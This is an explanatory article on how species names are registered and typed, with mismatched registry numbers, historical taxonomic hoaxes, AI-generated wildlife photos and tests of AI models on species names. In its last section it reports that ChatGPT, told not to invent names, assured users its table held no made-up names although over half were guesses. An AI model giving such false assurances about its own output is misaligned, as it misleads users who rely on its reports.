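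Neither proposal passed. May, Bensch and colleagues (2024), in *XII International Mycological Congress*, report that 80% of the advisory vote went against short sequences. That exceeded the 75% threshold for rejecting a proposal without debate unless somebody reintroduced it, and nobody did. Genomes drew 74% against, and the congress referred them to a committee that will report in 2027. At the previous congress, in 2018, May and Miller polled 520 mycologists and other eligible voters, and the vote against DNA types also exceeded the threshold. Botanists had meanwhile rejected two similar sets of proposals in the mail vote before their Madrid congress, which Turland thinks was largely because the specialist committees for algae and fungi did not support them. A new botanical committee is due to report in 2029.

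A third fungal proposal would not have changed the rules on types. Hawksworth, Kirk and Lücking suggested adding "nom. seq.", short for "sequence name" in Latin, to any designation based only on DNA, so that people could use the designation without mistaking it for an official name. The proposal needed 60% of the vote at the congress. A show of hands gave about 60.09%, but the three counters disagreed, and a paper ballot then gave 51.76%. So fungi known only from DNA still have no official names and no agreed way of marking unofficial ones.

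Hawksworth and his colleagues had warned that authors might lose patience and either ignore the code or follow the SeqCode, a separate code published in 2022 for bacteria and archaea (single-celled organisms that resemble bacteria). The SeqCode accepts a genome sequence as the type. The older code for these organisms requires a living culture, which nobody can supply for the many species that do not grow in the laboratory. A genome in a public database is also easier to examine than a specimen, because nobody has to travel to a museum or ask for a loan. But a microbiologist who suspects that a genome combines DNA from two species can only reanalyse the data, unless some of the original sample survives.

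### When the type itself is wrong

Having a type does not make a species distinct. Under the animal code, one specimen can even be the type of two species names, so two zoologists can each name the same animal and both names are official. Separate types do not prove separate species either, as in the case of the wasps *Trichopria aequata* and *T. isis*.

A type may also not match its label. A holotype may contain parts of more than one animal, by accident or through forgery, and a later author can then exclude the parts that do not belong. The holotype of the fossil *Cycloceras laevigatum*, which M'Coy named in 1844, was genuine but lacked the features specialists needed to identify it. In 1993 the Commission set it aside and designated a neotype.

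Kolenati named the flat bug *Aradus caucasicus* in 1857, but in 1993 Kerzhner and Heiss reported that its only surviving type belonged to another species. Under the usual rule, the name would have moved to that other species, and entomologists would have had to change the names they used for both bugs. The Commission avoided this in 1994 by accepting a neotype that matched how entomologists used the name. Kerzhner and Heiss could discover the error because a museum had kept the specimen, but they reported it 136 years after Kolenati named the species.

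## What does registering a name check?

Anyone who wants to examine a type specimen first has to find the publication that names it. Andrew Polaszek, then ICZN's executive secretary, complained that descriptions of new animals were "hidden" in thousands of specialised journals, monographs and CDs. A registry (the botanical code calls it a repository) is a database that records names or other objects and issues an identifier for each, which gives people one place to look.

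Each code has its own rules for registration, so what an entry proves depends on the organism. The SeqCode, the newer code for bacteria and archaea, is the only one under which curators examine a name before it becomes official.

| | Animals | Fungi | Algae and plants | Bacteria and archaea (SeqCode) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people register | Electronic publications; names are optional | Every new name, including new combinations; since 2019 also later choices of type | New names and choices of type, all optional | Names and the genomes that serve as their types |
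| When | Before publication | Before publication | Normally after publication | Can begin while the authors are writing the paper |
| Who does it | Anyone with an email address | The authors | The authors or anyone else | The authors; software also adds unofficial names from the literature |
| What they supply | An ISSN or ISBN and the name of an archive | The name, with a description and type or a reference to the older name | Proof of publication, with a description and type or a reference to the older name | The name, its derivation and data on the genome |
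| Who reviews it | Nobody | The code requires no review | The repository must receive the proof, but does not rule on the name | Curators |
| If nobody does it | Names in an online-only work do not count | The name does not count | No effect on the name | The name has no standing under the SeqCode |

### Animals

ICZN's registry, ZooBank, opened on 1 January 2008, and using it was optional at first. Then the Commission decided to accept works published only online, which are easier to alter or lose than print. ICZN's *Amendment of Articles 8, 9, 10, 21 and 78* (2012) made registration one of the conditions for accepting them. An online work must be registered in ZooBank before publication, state its date and contain evidence of the registration. Its ZooBank entry must give an ISSN or ISBN and name an organisation, other than the publisher, that is to archive the work permanently. The new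 names in the work don't need their own entries, nor do works printed on paper need to be registered.

The evidence of registration can be anything "that would be known only if the registration has occurred", such as the registration number or the exact date. Small errors are allowed if readers can still tell which ZooBank record belongs to the work. For example, the number may be missing its last digit, or the date may be wrong because the author forgot that ZooBank uses Coordinated Universal Time. But the record must be older than the publication, so an author who prints the date they plan to register and then forgets to do so cannot fix the mistake by registering after publication. A publisher who corrects a work and reissues it under the old number has also failed to register the new edition.

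The archive rule requires only a statement of intent to archive the work. The Commission first wanted to require that an archive hold the work within a year, but nobody would have known during that year whether the names in it counted. It compared the weaker requirement to the rule on holotypes, under which an author only has to state that the specimen will go to a collection.

ICZN's first draft, in 2008, would have required authors to register new names rather than whole works. It did not cover other acts in a zoological paper that affect names, such as a choice between two competing names. Those acts would have counted even in a paper whose new names were invalid for lack of registration. Requiring authors to register the acts too seemed unworkable, because an author can perform some of them without announcing it and would easily forget to register them. Requiring registration of the whole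 work avoided the problem and left the registration of names voluntary while ZooBank developed.

The amendment applies from the start of 2012, although the ICZN did not publish it until 4 September. ZooBank had no fields for the archive and the ISSN until that month, so no paper published online in January could have met the conditions at the time.

Registering a name in ZooBank takes a few minutes. According to *Electronic publications need registration in ZooBank to be available* (Krell and Pape, 2015), anyone with a working email address can open an account, and registration means only that a record exists and has a permanent identifier. No zoologist checks whether the species is new or whether the type specimen exists. ZooBank does warn users who leave the archive field blank.

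Krell and Pape wrote their guide because some authors and publishers were still not registering online works, or did not know what to enter and when, though they did not say how many. Names in an unregistered online work date from the printed edition if one follows. Otherwise they have no standing, and readers may well go on using them, since nothing about the paper looks wrong. There were also no clear rules for a work with an incomplete record. The commissioners generally thought its names should date from the day somebody filled in the last required field.

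Conversely, a reader can look up a genuine ZooBank number and find nothing. ZooBank hides a record until someone enters the date of publication, so that nobody learns of a new species early. If the author never enters the date, the record stays hidden even though the names are official.

ZooBank does not register new combinations either, because zoologists count moving a species to another genus as taxonomy. Mycologists treat each move as creating a new name, which needs its own registration number.

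### Fungi

Since 1 January 2013, a new fungal name has counted only if its protologue, the text that first publishes it, cites an identifier issued by a recognised repository. The three repositories, MycoBank, Index Fungorum and Fungal Names, share their data and draw new identifiers from separate blocks of numbers. To get an identifier, authors must supply the name with a description and type or, for a new combination, a reference to the older name. Since 2019, a later choice of type for an existing fungal name has also needed an identifier.

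A registry issues the identifier before the paper is published, when nobody can know what the authors will finally print. Under the fungal chapter of the Madrid Code, in IAPT's online text, the published information prevails if it differs from what was registered. A note to Article F.5.3 adds that issuing an identifier presumes that the authors will go on to meet the other requirements, but "does not by itself constitute or guarantee valid publication".

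*Trichoderma botryosum*, the name that failed in March 2021 for lack of a statement that its type culture was metabolically inactive, did have an identifier. *New species and records of Trichoderma isolated as mycoparasites and endophytes*, by María del Carmen Rodríguez and colleagues, described the fungus, which was found inside coffee plants in Ethiopia and Cameroon, and correctly cited the number MycoBank had issued, MB832341. But repositories don't require authors to supply the missing statement, so they could complete the registration without anyone noticing the gap.

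Rodríguez, Evans and colleagues (2021) fixed this on 22 September 2021. In *Author Correction*, they published *T. botryosum* again, along with three other species that had the same fault. They referred to the old description, specified a dried, inactive culture as the type, and cited a new number, MB840985. They could not reuse the first number because, under Article F.5.7, an identifier stays with the name or failed name for which the repository issued it. The same two words now have two genuine MycoBank numbers, one for a name that never became official and one for a name that dates from September 2021.

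The correction itself seems to contain an error. It lists the dried cultures of the first three species as numbers 47493, 47494 and 47495 in the collection, but the fourth as 477496, which probably has an extra 7. The name still stands, but anyone who requests that specimen from the collection may have to guess its number.

In a similar case, Correia, Azevedo and Caeiro (2024, *Correction*) had to obtain new MycoBank numbers for two genera and three combinations of marine fungi because their earlier paper gave the wrong pages for the older names. MycoBank had issued numbers for all of them the first time.

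### Ten numbers that belonged to other names

In February 2026 a paper by Li-Xue Mi and colleagues, *Funiliomycetaceae fam. nov. (Amphisphaeriales, Ascomycota) accommodating Funiliomyces*, moved ten species from the genus *Dactylaria* to *Funiliomyces*. It printed an Index Fungorum number under each new combination. All ten numbers were real but belonged to the species' older names. For *Funiliomyces acaciae*, for example, it gave IF819073, the number of *Dactylaria acaciae*, a name Crous published in 2016.

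The authors knew that new names needed numbers, since the same paper introduced a new family and a new species and gave a number to each. They seem to have assumed that a species keeps its number when it changes genus. That would be sensible in a database of species, but the repositories assign numbers to names, and a species' name changes when its genus does.

Mi, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Corrigendum*, corrected the mistake in May. They had registered none of the ten combinations before publication, so none of them counted. They republished nine with new numbers, such as IF905125 for *F. acaciae*. They had also misspelled the tenth as "*Funiliomyces bisepatus*", and the correct spelling, *Funiliomyces biseptatus*, already belonged to a different fungus from Brazil. The paper's own tables listed both fungi under the same name. The Japanese species is now *Funiliomyces biseptatisporus*,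 with the number IF905139.

The DNA evidence for moving the species was the same in May as in February. But for those three months the ten combinations had no standing, and another mycologist could have published any of them properly and become its author.

Each of the ten numbers was a mismatched identifier, and checking only that the number existed would have missed the error. Somebody who looked up IF819073 in Index Fungorum would have found a genuine record, with a species name ending in *acaciae*. To catch the error, they would have had to compare the full names in the record and the paper.

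### When a wrong number can be corrected

A name can still count if its registration number is published with a mistake, as happened with two names in 2013. Soop published the mushroom *Cortinarius peristeris* with the number "MB 564", which was missing the last three digits of the number MycoBank had issued, MB 564220. Parra published *Leucoagaricus vindobonensis* with MB 807352 instead of MB 805372, swapping the 5 and the 7.

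Under Article F.5.6, an incorrectly cited identifier is a correctable error if a repository had issued the right one before the protologue appeared. Mycologists adopted this rule at their 2018 congress, and May, Redhead and colleagues (2019), in *Chapter F of the International Code of Nomenclature*, explain that it is retroactive. Some authors had already republished a name because the first attempt had the wrong number, and mycologists may now disregard those repeats.

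So the printed digits matter less than whether a repository issued a number for the name before publication. The yeast name "Priceomyces fermenticarens" failed in 2016 for the same reason as the *Funiliomyces* combinations. Its authors cited number 310255, which belonged to the older name *Candida fermenticarens*, and no repository had issued a number for the new one. MycoBank added the failed name to its database as MB 818676, but only afterwards, which was too late. The combination became official in 2017 with a different number, MB 818692. If Index Fungorum had issued numbers for the ten *Funiliomyces* combinations beforehand, the authors could presumably have printed the same wrong numbers and corrected them later.

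Leaving the number out is worse than getting it wrong. Index Fungorum issued IF 551419 for "Austropleospora archidendri", but the 2015 paper that published the combination omitted it. The name was therefore not validly published, although anyone could have looked the number up. Bien and Damm (2020), in *Corrigendum*, had to validate a combination in the genus *Cadophora* because they had printed it without a number.

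May and colleagues distinguish between "issuing" and "assigning" an identifier. A repository issues one to an author who needs it for a forthcoming paper. It assigns one for its own records, such as when it corrects a spelling or adds a name that somebody published without a number. An assigned number looks the same as an issued one, but does not make a name official. The genus name "Nigelia" was published without a number in 2017. MycoBank later assigned it MB 823565, but its authors still had to publish the name again with a new number.

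Mycologists may now cite a registration number in place of a name's authors, but not in place of the name itself. The name is therefore still printed next to the number, so a reader can see when the two disagree and can usually recover from a wrong digit.

### Algae and plants

Registration is voluntary for algae and plants, and an identifier does not affect whether a name is valid. Article 42 of the Madrid Code describes these identifiers as stable digital references to the information in the original publication.

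Under the standard procedure, unlike the fungal one, publication comes before registration. Before a repository issues a number, someone must supply proof that the name has appeared in print or in an acceptable electronic form. A PDF, a scan of the page or a link to a free copy will do. The submission must also include either the description and type or the reference to an older name, plus an illustration for a new alga. Any botanist who finds a name in an old journal can submit the evidence, not just the author.

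This is better evidence that a name exists than a fungal number is, because the publication already exists. A mycologist may obtain a number and never publish. However, this may miss some names, because nobody has to submit them.

The code also allows botanists to experiment with registration. A body that wants recognition as a repository must first run a public trial for at least a year. The botanists' General Committee may then appoint some repositories to issue numbers before publication, as mycologists do, but registration remains voluntary even in that case.

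### Bacteria and archaea

Registration under the SeqCode comes closest to a review. Microbiologists normally compare a new genome with those of known species using average nucleotide identity, which measures how closely two genomes match over the stretches they share. If the figure is below 95% for every described species, the genome probably belongs to a new one.

The authors can then begin registering the name while they are still writing the paper. They enter the name and information about the genome, and curators check the quality of the data, whether the species already has another name, and whether the new name and its stated derivation are correctly formed. If they find no problems, the curators accept the name provisionally.

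The curators check more than the other systems do, but their check still depends on the data. A good-quality genome can come from a wrongly labelled sample, and nobody can tell from the sequence alone where the sample was collected.

An entry in this registry is not always an official name either. Software searches the literature for names that microbiologists have used informally, often for organisms nobody has grown, so that somebody can later make them official. An undated listing from the SeqCode Registry had 40,970 public names. The first few, including "Wirthibacterota", came from a 2023 paper and had the status "Automated discovery", while names that met a code's requirements were in a separate category. Somebody who checked only whether a name was in the registry would have missed this difference.

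### Should every name need registration?

When Polaszek and other zoologists proposed ZooBank in 2005, the original plan was to require registration for every new animal name, in print or online. Registration would start out voluntary and become compulsory only once zoologists supported it and there was money to run the registry for at least ten years. Polaszek argued that a complete register would make names freely available and could alert people to new species in the groups they study. Registration could also include checks on whether a name met the code.

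Compulsory registration also makes a missing record informative, as the fungal rule shows. A fungal name published since 2013 is not official unless a repository issued a number for it, so finding no record in any of the three repositories is good reason to reject the name. A missing record is much weaker evidence against an animal name, because the name may have appeared in a printed journal without being registered, or its record may be hidden. It is weaker still for plants, and the false poppy name *M. jiajinshanensis* has prompted a call for a global register.

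But a compulsory number is one more thing to get wrong. The *Funiliomyces* species had descriptions and types, but their new combinations failed because of a paperwork error. The authors fixed it within three months, which supporters of a strict rule can cite in its defence, but a mistake in an obscure journal might go unnoticed for years while other people use the name. If zoologists adopted the fungal rule, they would probably see many such failures in the first few years.

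A code that requires registration also depends on the registry staying open. If a repository or an essential part of the system stops working, the mycologists' committee can set the requirement aside.

Old names are harder to deal with because a rule for registering new names doesn't cover those published since 1758, so Polaszek also wanted zoologists to register existing names. The animal code already has a drastic tool for this, the List of Available Names. Specialists compile all the names in a group up to a certain date, and once the Commission adopts their list, any name within its scope that they left out is no longer available. The list makes it clear which old names are available, but only for groups where specialists have done this work.

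Publishers can take over some of this work from authors. Since November 2013 the journal *ZooKeys* has registered its papers in ZooBank automatically as part of production, and Krell and Pape recommended that other publishers do the same. Automatic registration makes missing numbers and late registrations less likely, but it doesn't check whether the author identified the animal correctly.

In 2012 the Commission deliberately left open whether registering names should be compulsory, noting that voluntary registration would allow a better-informed decision if anyone later proposed the change. The natural place for it is the fifth edition of the animal code. The 2005 proposal expressed the hope that this edition would be finished by 2008, but the ICZN's call for new commissioners, with nominations due before 1 January 2027, still lists preparing the next edition among their duties.

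## Have invented species got past the rules?

The codes for naming animals, plants and fungi require no outside check, so an author who invents an animal, or believes in someone else's invention, can publish a name for it. Whether the invention is discovered depends on who looks at it later. Hoaxes of this kind go back about three centuries.

### Animals that nobody had caught

In 1818 Constantine Rafinesque, a naturalist exploring the Ohio River valley, stayed for more than a week at the Kentucky home of John James Audubon, the bird painter. Audubon made up local animals and described them to him. Over the next two years Rafinesque published eleven imaginary fishes and ten imaginary "wild rats" as new species, as Woodman recounts in *Pranked by Audubon* (2016).

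Zoologists had no code at the time, and Rafinesque described the invented rats without specimens. He also described an eleventh rat, *Musculus leucopus*, which was real and is now called *Peromyscus leucopus*, the white-footed mouse. A reader in 1820 had only Rafinesque's word that any of the eleven existed.

The fake fishes went undetected for about fifty years, even though their supposed features included bulletproof scales. Zoologists had found out the truth by the 1870s, according to Atlas Obscura's *Audubon Made Up at Least 28 Fake Species to Prank a Rival*. The link between the rodents and Audubon took nearly two centuries to emerge. Smithsonian Magazine's *Audubon Pranked Fellow Naturalist by Making Up Fake Rodents* points to a likely reason: Rafinesque credited Audubon with the fishes but not with the rodents. Anyone who suspected one fish could look for others credited to Audubon.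 For the rodents, Woodman had to work partly from Rafinesque's unpublished sketches.

The animal code would now require Rafinesque to fix a holotype. He could still satisfy this requirement by choosing the animal shown in a drawing, much as Marshall and Evenhuis chose the bee fly in their photographs. But readers would see at once that no museum had a specimen.

The Loch Ness monster also got its scientific name from pictures. In December 1975 the naturalist Peter Scott and the American lawyer Robert Rines published the name *Nessiteras rhombopteryx* in *Nature*, based on underwater photographs, hoping that a formal name would help get the animal legal protection. The name turned out to be an anagram of "Monster hoax by Sir Peter S", though Scott seems to have been sincere. The rule against naming hypothetical animals was easy to apply here because most zoologists already doubted that the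 monster existed, whereas nobody in 1820 had the same reason to doubt a Kentucky rat.

### Specimens that somebody had altered

In the early 1700s William Charlton gave his friend James Petiver, a London apothecary, a yellow butterfly with a blue moon on each wing. Petiver described it, and in 1763 Linnaeus included it in a book on rare insects as *Papilio ecclipsis*. The Danish entomologist Johann Christian Fabricius later examined the specimen in the British Museum and saw that somebody had painted the moons on a common brimstone. His discovery is usually dated to 1793, thirty years after Linnaeus published the name. Ryan writes in *The Creatures Born From Code* that a furious curator reportedly stamped the butterfly to dust, and that nobody knows whether Charlton meant to deceive anyone.

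Fabricius could expose the fake because the museum had kept the insect. If the story about the curator is true, nobody could repeat his examination afterwards. The butterfly under the paint was a real common brimstone, a species Linnaeus had named in 1758. Today's code would therefore not need to cancel the name *P. ecclipsis*, which would be a later name for the same species.

More safeguards applied to Piltdown man. In December 1912 Charles Dawson, a solicitor who collected fossils, and Arthur Smith Woodward, a geologist at the Natural History Museum in London, presented pieces of skull and jaw from a gravel pit in Sussex. Woodward named them as a new genus and species of early human, *Eoanthropus dawsoni*. Zoologists had international rules by then, Woodward published a description with the name, and a national museum held the bones. But the skull was human and the jaw came from an ape,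 and somebody had stained the bones and filed the teeth to make them seem to belong together.

In 1953, 41 years after Piltdown Man was announced, Joseph Weiner, Kenneth Oakley and Wilfrid Le Gros Clark used chemical tests and a closer examination of the teeth to show that it was a forgery. The specimen had not prevented the false species from being accepted, and probably helped it gain acceptance, since a skull in a museum is more persuasive than a drawing. But it did let later researchers run tests that nobody had run in 1912.

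### Real specimens from the wrong place

A forger can also use a real specimen and lie about where it came from. People on the forum of iNaturalist, a website where volunteers post and identify photographs of wild organisms, recalled two British frauds that each took decades to prove, in the thread *Article on AI generated image(s) on iNat*. In the 1940s, a botanist planted rare plants on a Scottish island to support his theories. In the Hastings Rarities case, dealers or collectors passed off bird specimens as British in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Many would have been the first of their species in the country.

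Neither case involved a new species name, but the label on a type specimen could be false too. A zoologist can usually identify a bird's species from its skin, but may not be able to tell where the bird came from. If the label gives the wrong place, the name still belongs to the right species, but zoologists will be wrong about where that species lives. The error could also affect the choice of a neotype, the specimen that replaces a lost type, because zoologists would look for one in the same wrong place.

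### Names that follow the rules but rest on little

An author can cause trouble without forging anything. Since 2013 zoologists have been arguing about what some of them call "taxonomic vandalism". Deprá (2025), in *The “Kaiserian shortfall”, fishes, and the regulation of taxonomy by the Code*, says critics mostly apply the term to authors who publish new names based on other researchers' results. Suppose a research group publishes DNA evidence that one snake species is really two, but wants more data before naming the second. Somebody else can publish a name first, with a short description, and under the principle of priority the group must then use that name.

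Some herpetologists, who study reptiles and amphibians, decided to boycott such names. They proposed replacements, known as "aspidonyms", and used them even though this broke the rule on priority. They also asked the Commission to suppress the names they objected to, but it refused. The older names remain official, while some specialists avoid them. As a result, one species can have two names in current use, each from a genuine publication.

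The Commission's neutrality has a practical defence. Zoologists can usually settle which of two names is older by comparing publication dates, whatever they think of the authors. They would need an inquiry each time to decide whether an author took somebody else's idea, or did the work too badly for the name to deserve protection. And if commissioners could cancel a name because of its author's conduct, people would ask them to cancel many others, including names from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

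Such requests have come instead from people who want to replace names on ethical grounds, for example those of North American fishes named after people with racist or sexist views. In Ceriaco (2023), members of the Commission argued against these proposals. *Protecting stable biological nomenclatural systems enables universal communication*, an appeal in *BioScience*, likewise defended neutral codes, arguing that "no subjective proposals should be allowed to undermine them". Neither text was about vandalism, but much the same argument applies to it. Once the rules take account of who deserves to have named a species, people who disagree about that will use different names.

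Deprá, who works on South American fishes, thinks this neutrality does too much harm. He worries more about descriptions so poor that nobody can tell which fish they refer to than about stolen discoveries. In his main example, a 2003 paper distinguished *Bryconamericus carlosi* from its relatives by features of its skeleton, including a count of 33 vertebrae and the lack of a nasal bone. The author had examined the bones of one specimen, after making its flesh transparent and staining the skeleton, and listed no related fishes he had compared it with. Deprá suspects that the nasal bone came off during preparation, because it is only weakly attached to the skull.

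This diagnosis may well be wrong, but it satisfies Article 13. It also appeared in a proper journal, published by a museum in Turin. Deprá complains that a regional Italian journal was unlikely to find reviewers who knew the fishes.

Other authors avoid reviewers altogether by publishing their own papers. Deprá thinks the code may allow someone to print a few copies at home and send them to local libraries. He counts 4,774 new freshwater fishes described worldwide between 2006 and 2024, of which 93 (about 2%) were described by a single author who, he says, has mostly self-published. Those 93 are not necessarily all mistakes.

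Deprá would change the code to recognise only online works in English that include an exhaustive diagnosis and appear in journals that scientific societies have selected and the Commission has approved. A list of approved journals would stop people from self-publishing names, but it would also give whoever compiled it a good deal of power over who may name animals. Expert review doesn't guarantee that a species is real, since many experts accepted Piltdown man.

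Retracting a paper doesn't remove the names it introduced. ICZN's *Declaration 46* added a rule to the code that a retraction "does not affect the availability" of any new name in the work, unless the Commission decides otherwise. The rule prevents a journal, or an author who has changed their mind, from removing a name. But if a journal retracts a description for fraud, a name that met the formal requirements still counts under the code, and zoologists have to explain why nobody should use it.

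### Photographs of animals that never lived

No nomenclature code covers ordinary records of where a known species lives, and many of these now rely on photographs. In 2020 somebody posted a picture on social media of what looked like a goblin shark, a rare deep-sea species, on a beach in Greece. Two years later a survey of unusual Mediterranean species included it as a record, with the photograph as the only evidence. According to Campos and colleagues, specialists objected that the gill slits, teeth and body proportions were wrong. The researchers who had reported it replied that the animal was probably an embryo, then withdrew both the record and the reply in 2023. The specialists only had to show that the picture did not match the shark, not how somebody had made it.

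Campos and his colleagues also tested how well people could recognise artificial animals by showing nine pictures, made with 2023 image generators, to 621 people from universities and the general public. Six of the pictures each got an average rating of about 4 on a scale from 1 (completely false) to 5 (real). The most convincing picture showed a white leopard with black stripes and looked like a photograph from an automatic camera in the forest. Only 21 people called it a fake. Another picture showed a catfish preserved in a jar of alcohol in a scientific collection, so a forger could also have faked a photograph of a museum specimen. The participants were not specialists in the animals, but image generators have improved since 2023.

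In November 2025 a Scottish birding site carried a photograph of a willow tit at a feeder in north-east Scotland, where the species is extremely rare. The bird was entirely AI-generated. Alexander Lees, an ecologist at Manchester Metropolitan University, noticed that its feet and beak were deformed, and told Ryan that it had almost fooled some ornithologists.

Lees thinks a more common problem is people using AI to improve photographs of real birds. The Next Web's *A rare bird appeared in Brazil. AI had put it there* describes one case. An iNaturalist user in Brazil asked an AI tool to make a picture of an epaulet oriole, a common local bird, "look better". The tool turned it into something like a red-winged blackbird, a North American species, and the picture became the first record of that species in the area. People on the site noticed the error and hid the image.

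For an article in *Nature Ecology & Evolution* in July 2026, Lees and his colleagues reproduced the effect with a different photograph of an epaulet oriole and Google's Gemini 3. They predicted, but did not test, that the result would fool both expert ornithologists and bird-identification software. eBird, a database of bird sightings run from Cornell University, reprints the images in its rules on editing. It also shows a photograph of a grasshopper sparrow that an AI tool had "enhanced". The tool removed the food from the bird's bill, generated a new lower bill and added a dark stripe that the species does not have. eBird warns that its curators could find such changes very hard to detect.

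An honest birdwatcher can thus alter a photograph without knowing it, much as somebody once altered Charlton's butterfly. Fabricius could examine the butterfly's wings, but a curator who has only the edited picture has no original to examine. The original photograph may still be on the birdwatcher's camera, so the first thing to ask for is the unedited file.

eBird now prefers a blurry photograph to one that AI has sharpened, and suggests a written description or a sketch made at the time if there is no photograph. It hides images that are largely AI-made, and treats a rare-bird record that relies on one as falsified. iNaturalist's *What should I do if I find an artificially generated image* tells users how to flag such pictures, which the site then replaces with a notice. It also downgrades the record to "casual", which keeps it out of the data that researchers normally use. False pictures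 can do further harm because developers train identification software on these collections.

### How common are the fakes?

The July article reports several hundred suspect images in iNaturalist, the Brazilian site WikiAves and the Macaulay Library, which stores eBird's photographs. On iNaturalist, users had flagged about 1,400 of more than 610 million images, roughly 600 of them as completely generated, according to The Next Web. That is about two flags per million images, but the count would miss any fake good enough to avoid suspicion.

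The economist Xinming Du tried to estimate the effect on eBird in Brazil without relying on flags. Her main result, quoted later in *Article on AI generated image(s) on iNat*, is that records of rare species in unsuitable places rose by about 22% after AI tools became common. For example, records of the harpy eagle, which needs continuous rainforest, began to appear in municipalities with almost no forest left.

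Other people in the thread doubted that AI had caused the increase in implausible records. An eBird reviewer in Brazil said that visitors often start a list at their hotel and leave it running while they drive to distant forests, so the whole day's birds are mapped to the town. Another objected that most eBird records need no photograph, so there is little reason to fake one. These comments are informal, but they point to a real gap in the evidence. To show that AI pictures caused the increase, somebody would have to check the photographs attached to the implausible records, and nobody in the quoted passages reports having done so.

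### A proposal to ban AI images

Kris Anderson, a mantis specialist, has asked the Commission to act. On iNaturalist he found a picture of a dead leaf mantis, supposedly from a forest in Malaysia. The head, antennae and body patterns did not match any species he knew, and he concluded that somebody had made the picture with AI. It was the second such mantis he had reported. Anderson (2026) writes in *Synthetic Species in Practice* that the first had obvious anatomical impossibilities, but this one was plausible enough that non-specialists might not realise it was fake.

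Anderson had responded to the first in March with *Synthetic Species* (2026), which calls on the Commission to formally prohibit AI-generated images in taxonomy. Members of the iNaturalist forum pointed out that it was an opinion piece based on a single observation, in a journal that Anderson appeared to publish himself. One of them looked through several volumes and still thought he raised worthwhile points. The evidence for a wave of false mantises is thin. Anderson and Lees both told Ryan they feared somebody would publish an AI-made species in the scientific literature, but neither pointed to a case where it had happened.

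A ban would add less to the animal code than it seems to. If an author names a species from a picture of an animal that never existed, the rule against hypothetical animals already excludes the name. If the picture is an altered photograph of a real animal, the provision on pictures presumably makes that animal the type, so the name belongs to its species. A taxonomist who discovered that a "new blackbird" was an oriole could treat its name as a later name for the oriole, as with the painted brimstone.

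Under a ban, by contrast, such a name would never count. The Commission wouldn't have to judge anyone's taxonomy, since the code already has rules on what can serve as a type. But somebody would have to show that AI had altered the picture, and decide whether the noise reduction built into an ordinary camera counts as AI. Requiring a deposited specimen, as Nemésio wanted, would be simpler to apply, but it would also rule out honest photographs. Neither rule would have affected the willow tit or the Brazilian blackbird, because the Commission has no authority over records of known species.

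### What kept false species out, and what exposed them

Entry checks catch some inventions. The Atlas of Living Australia, a national database of wildlife records, told Ryan that it had filtered out unicorns, tyrannosaurs and "anonymous lovers". Lees told The Guardian that nobody would fall for a toucan in Siberia. Such filters work on absurd claims, but they are unlikely to catch an unfamiliar rat from Kentucky or a slightly wrong mantis, because a naturalist might really find something like that.

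In the older cases, the requirements for naming a species helped people correct false records more than they prevented them. Fabricius and the Piltdown investigators had an object to examine, and the zoologists who unmasked Audubon's fishes had the name of the man who had supplied them. For the shark, the tit and the mantis there was only a picture, and exposing the fake depended on a specialist seeing it and knowing the anatomy well enough to object. A better picture could have passed that check, but however well the butterfly was painted, the paint would still have been on its wings for an examiner to find.

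People seem to have exposed the recent fakes within a few years, whereas the old ones took decades or centuries, perhaps partly because thousands of people can now see a photograph on the day somebody posts it. But any AI-made animal that will take fifty years to expose, as Audubon's fishes did, would still be in the databases today. Nobody can calculate how often invented species get past the rules, because the literature includes only the ones that somebody caught.

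## How often do AI systems give false identifiers?

False identifiers from an AI system are easier to count than invented species, because a researcher can ask a model thousands of questions and look up every answer. Since 2023, researchers have tested models this way on species names, database codes and citations. Others have searched millions of published papers for references to works that do not exist.

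A rate means little unless we know what the researchers counted. Some counted only nonexistent identifiers, while others also counted mismatched ones. In the studies of codes and DOIs that separated the two, mismatched identifiers usually outnumbered nonexistent ones, so counting only the nonexistent ones can leave out most of the mistakes. Many of the figures are also old, and a rate from a 2023 model probably overstates how often the best models now invent identifiers.

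### Species names

After tracing the false poppy name, the botanists at the Royal Botanic Garden Edinburgh ran a small test on what they call version 3 of ChatGPT. They gave it the English names of thirty British plants in the daisy family, mostly obscure, and asked for a table of the scientific names. Some answers were so obviously made up that the botanists asked again, adding "don't make up any names". ChatGPT replied that the new table contained no made-up names, but over half of its answers were still guesses.

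The AI system got Shoolbred's hawkweed right, as *Hieracium shoolbredii*. For Beacons hawkweed, whose correct name is *H. breconicola*, it gave *Hieracium beaconsense*, an unpublished name that clumsily Latinizes the English one. For fleshy-leaved hawkweed it gave "Hieracium fleshy-leaved".

Other guesses happened to match existing names. ChatGPT called the green-leaved hawkweed, *Hieracium chlorophyllum*, *H. viridiflorum*, which means "green-flowered". That name appears on a handful of dried specimens, probably as a misspelling of *H. viridifolium*. ChatGPT called the wide-stalked dandelion *Taraxacum platycarpum*, the name of a real species from Japan and Korea. Botanists have named so many hawkweeds and dandelions that a plausible guess has a good chance of matching an existing name. The botanists were surprised that nobody had yet published *Taraxacum acutifolium*, which ChatGPT invented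 for the acute-leaved dandelion. If somebody publishes that name for another plant, ChatGPT's answer will change from a nonexistent identifier to a mismatched one.

The "over half" figure includes both kinds of error, which the botanists did not count separately. They also said that this was not a serious assessment. The model is long out of date, and even when it was current, thirty names from two or three difficult groups would not have given a general error rate.

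Microbiologists have tested many more models, but on a different skill. Münch, Safaei and colleagues, in *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, an undated web report hosted by Germany's Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research, made up 200 names and asked 57 models how much they knew about each. The names came in four sets of fifty:

- pairs of English words, such as "Blue Apple"
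- pairs of Latin words, such as "Corpus magnum"
- a real genus with an invented species, such as "Escherichia phantasmus"
- an invented genus with a real species word, such as "Pseudobacterium coli".

The models had to rate their knowledge as limited, moderate or extensive, and two of the three versions of the question also let them answer that they had no information. The best models claimed moderate or extensive knowledge of the fake bacteria in 0–0.5% of answers, and the worst in about 65%. If "limited" also counts as a false claim, the range is roughly 0.5% to 92%, although one version offered no lower answer than "limited".

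The results suggest that the leading models of the time had almost stopped claiming knowledge of bacteria that do not exist. But a quarter of the names were English phrases that no microbiologist would mistake for a species, which made the test easier. The test also measures only whether a model accepts a false name it is given. A model that claims no knowledge of *Escherichia phantasmus* might still produce a false name when asked which bacterium breaks down a particular chemical.

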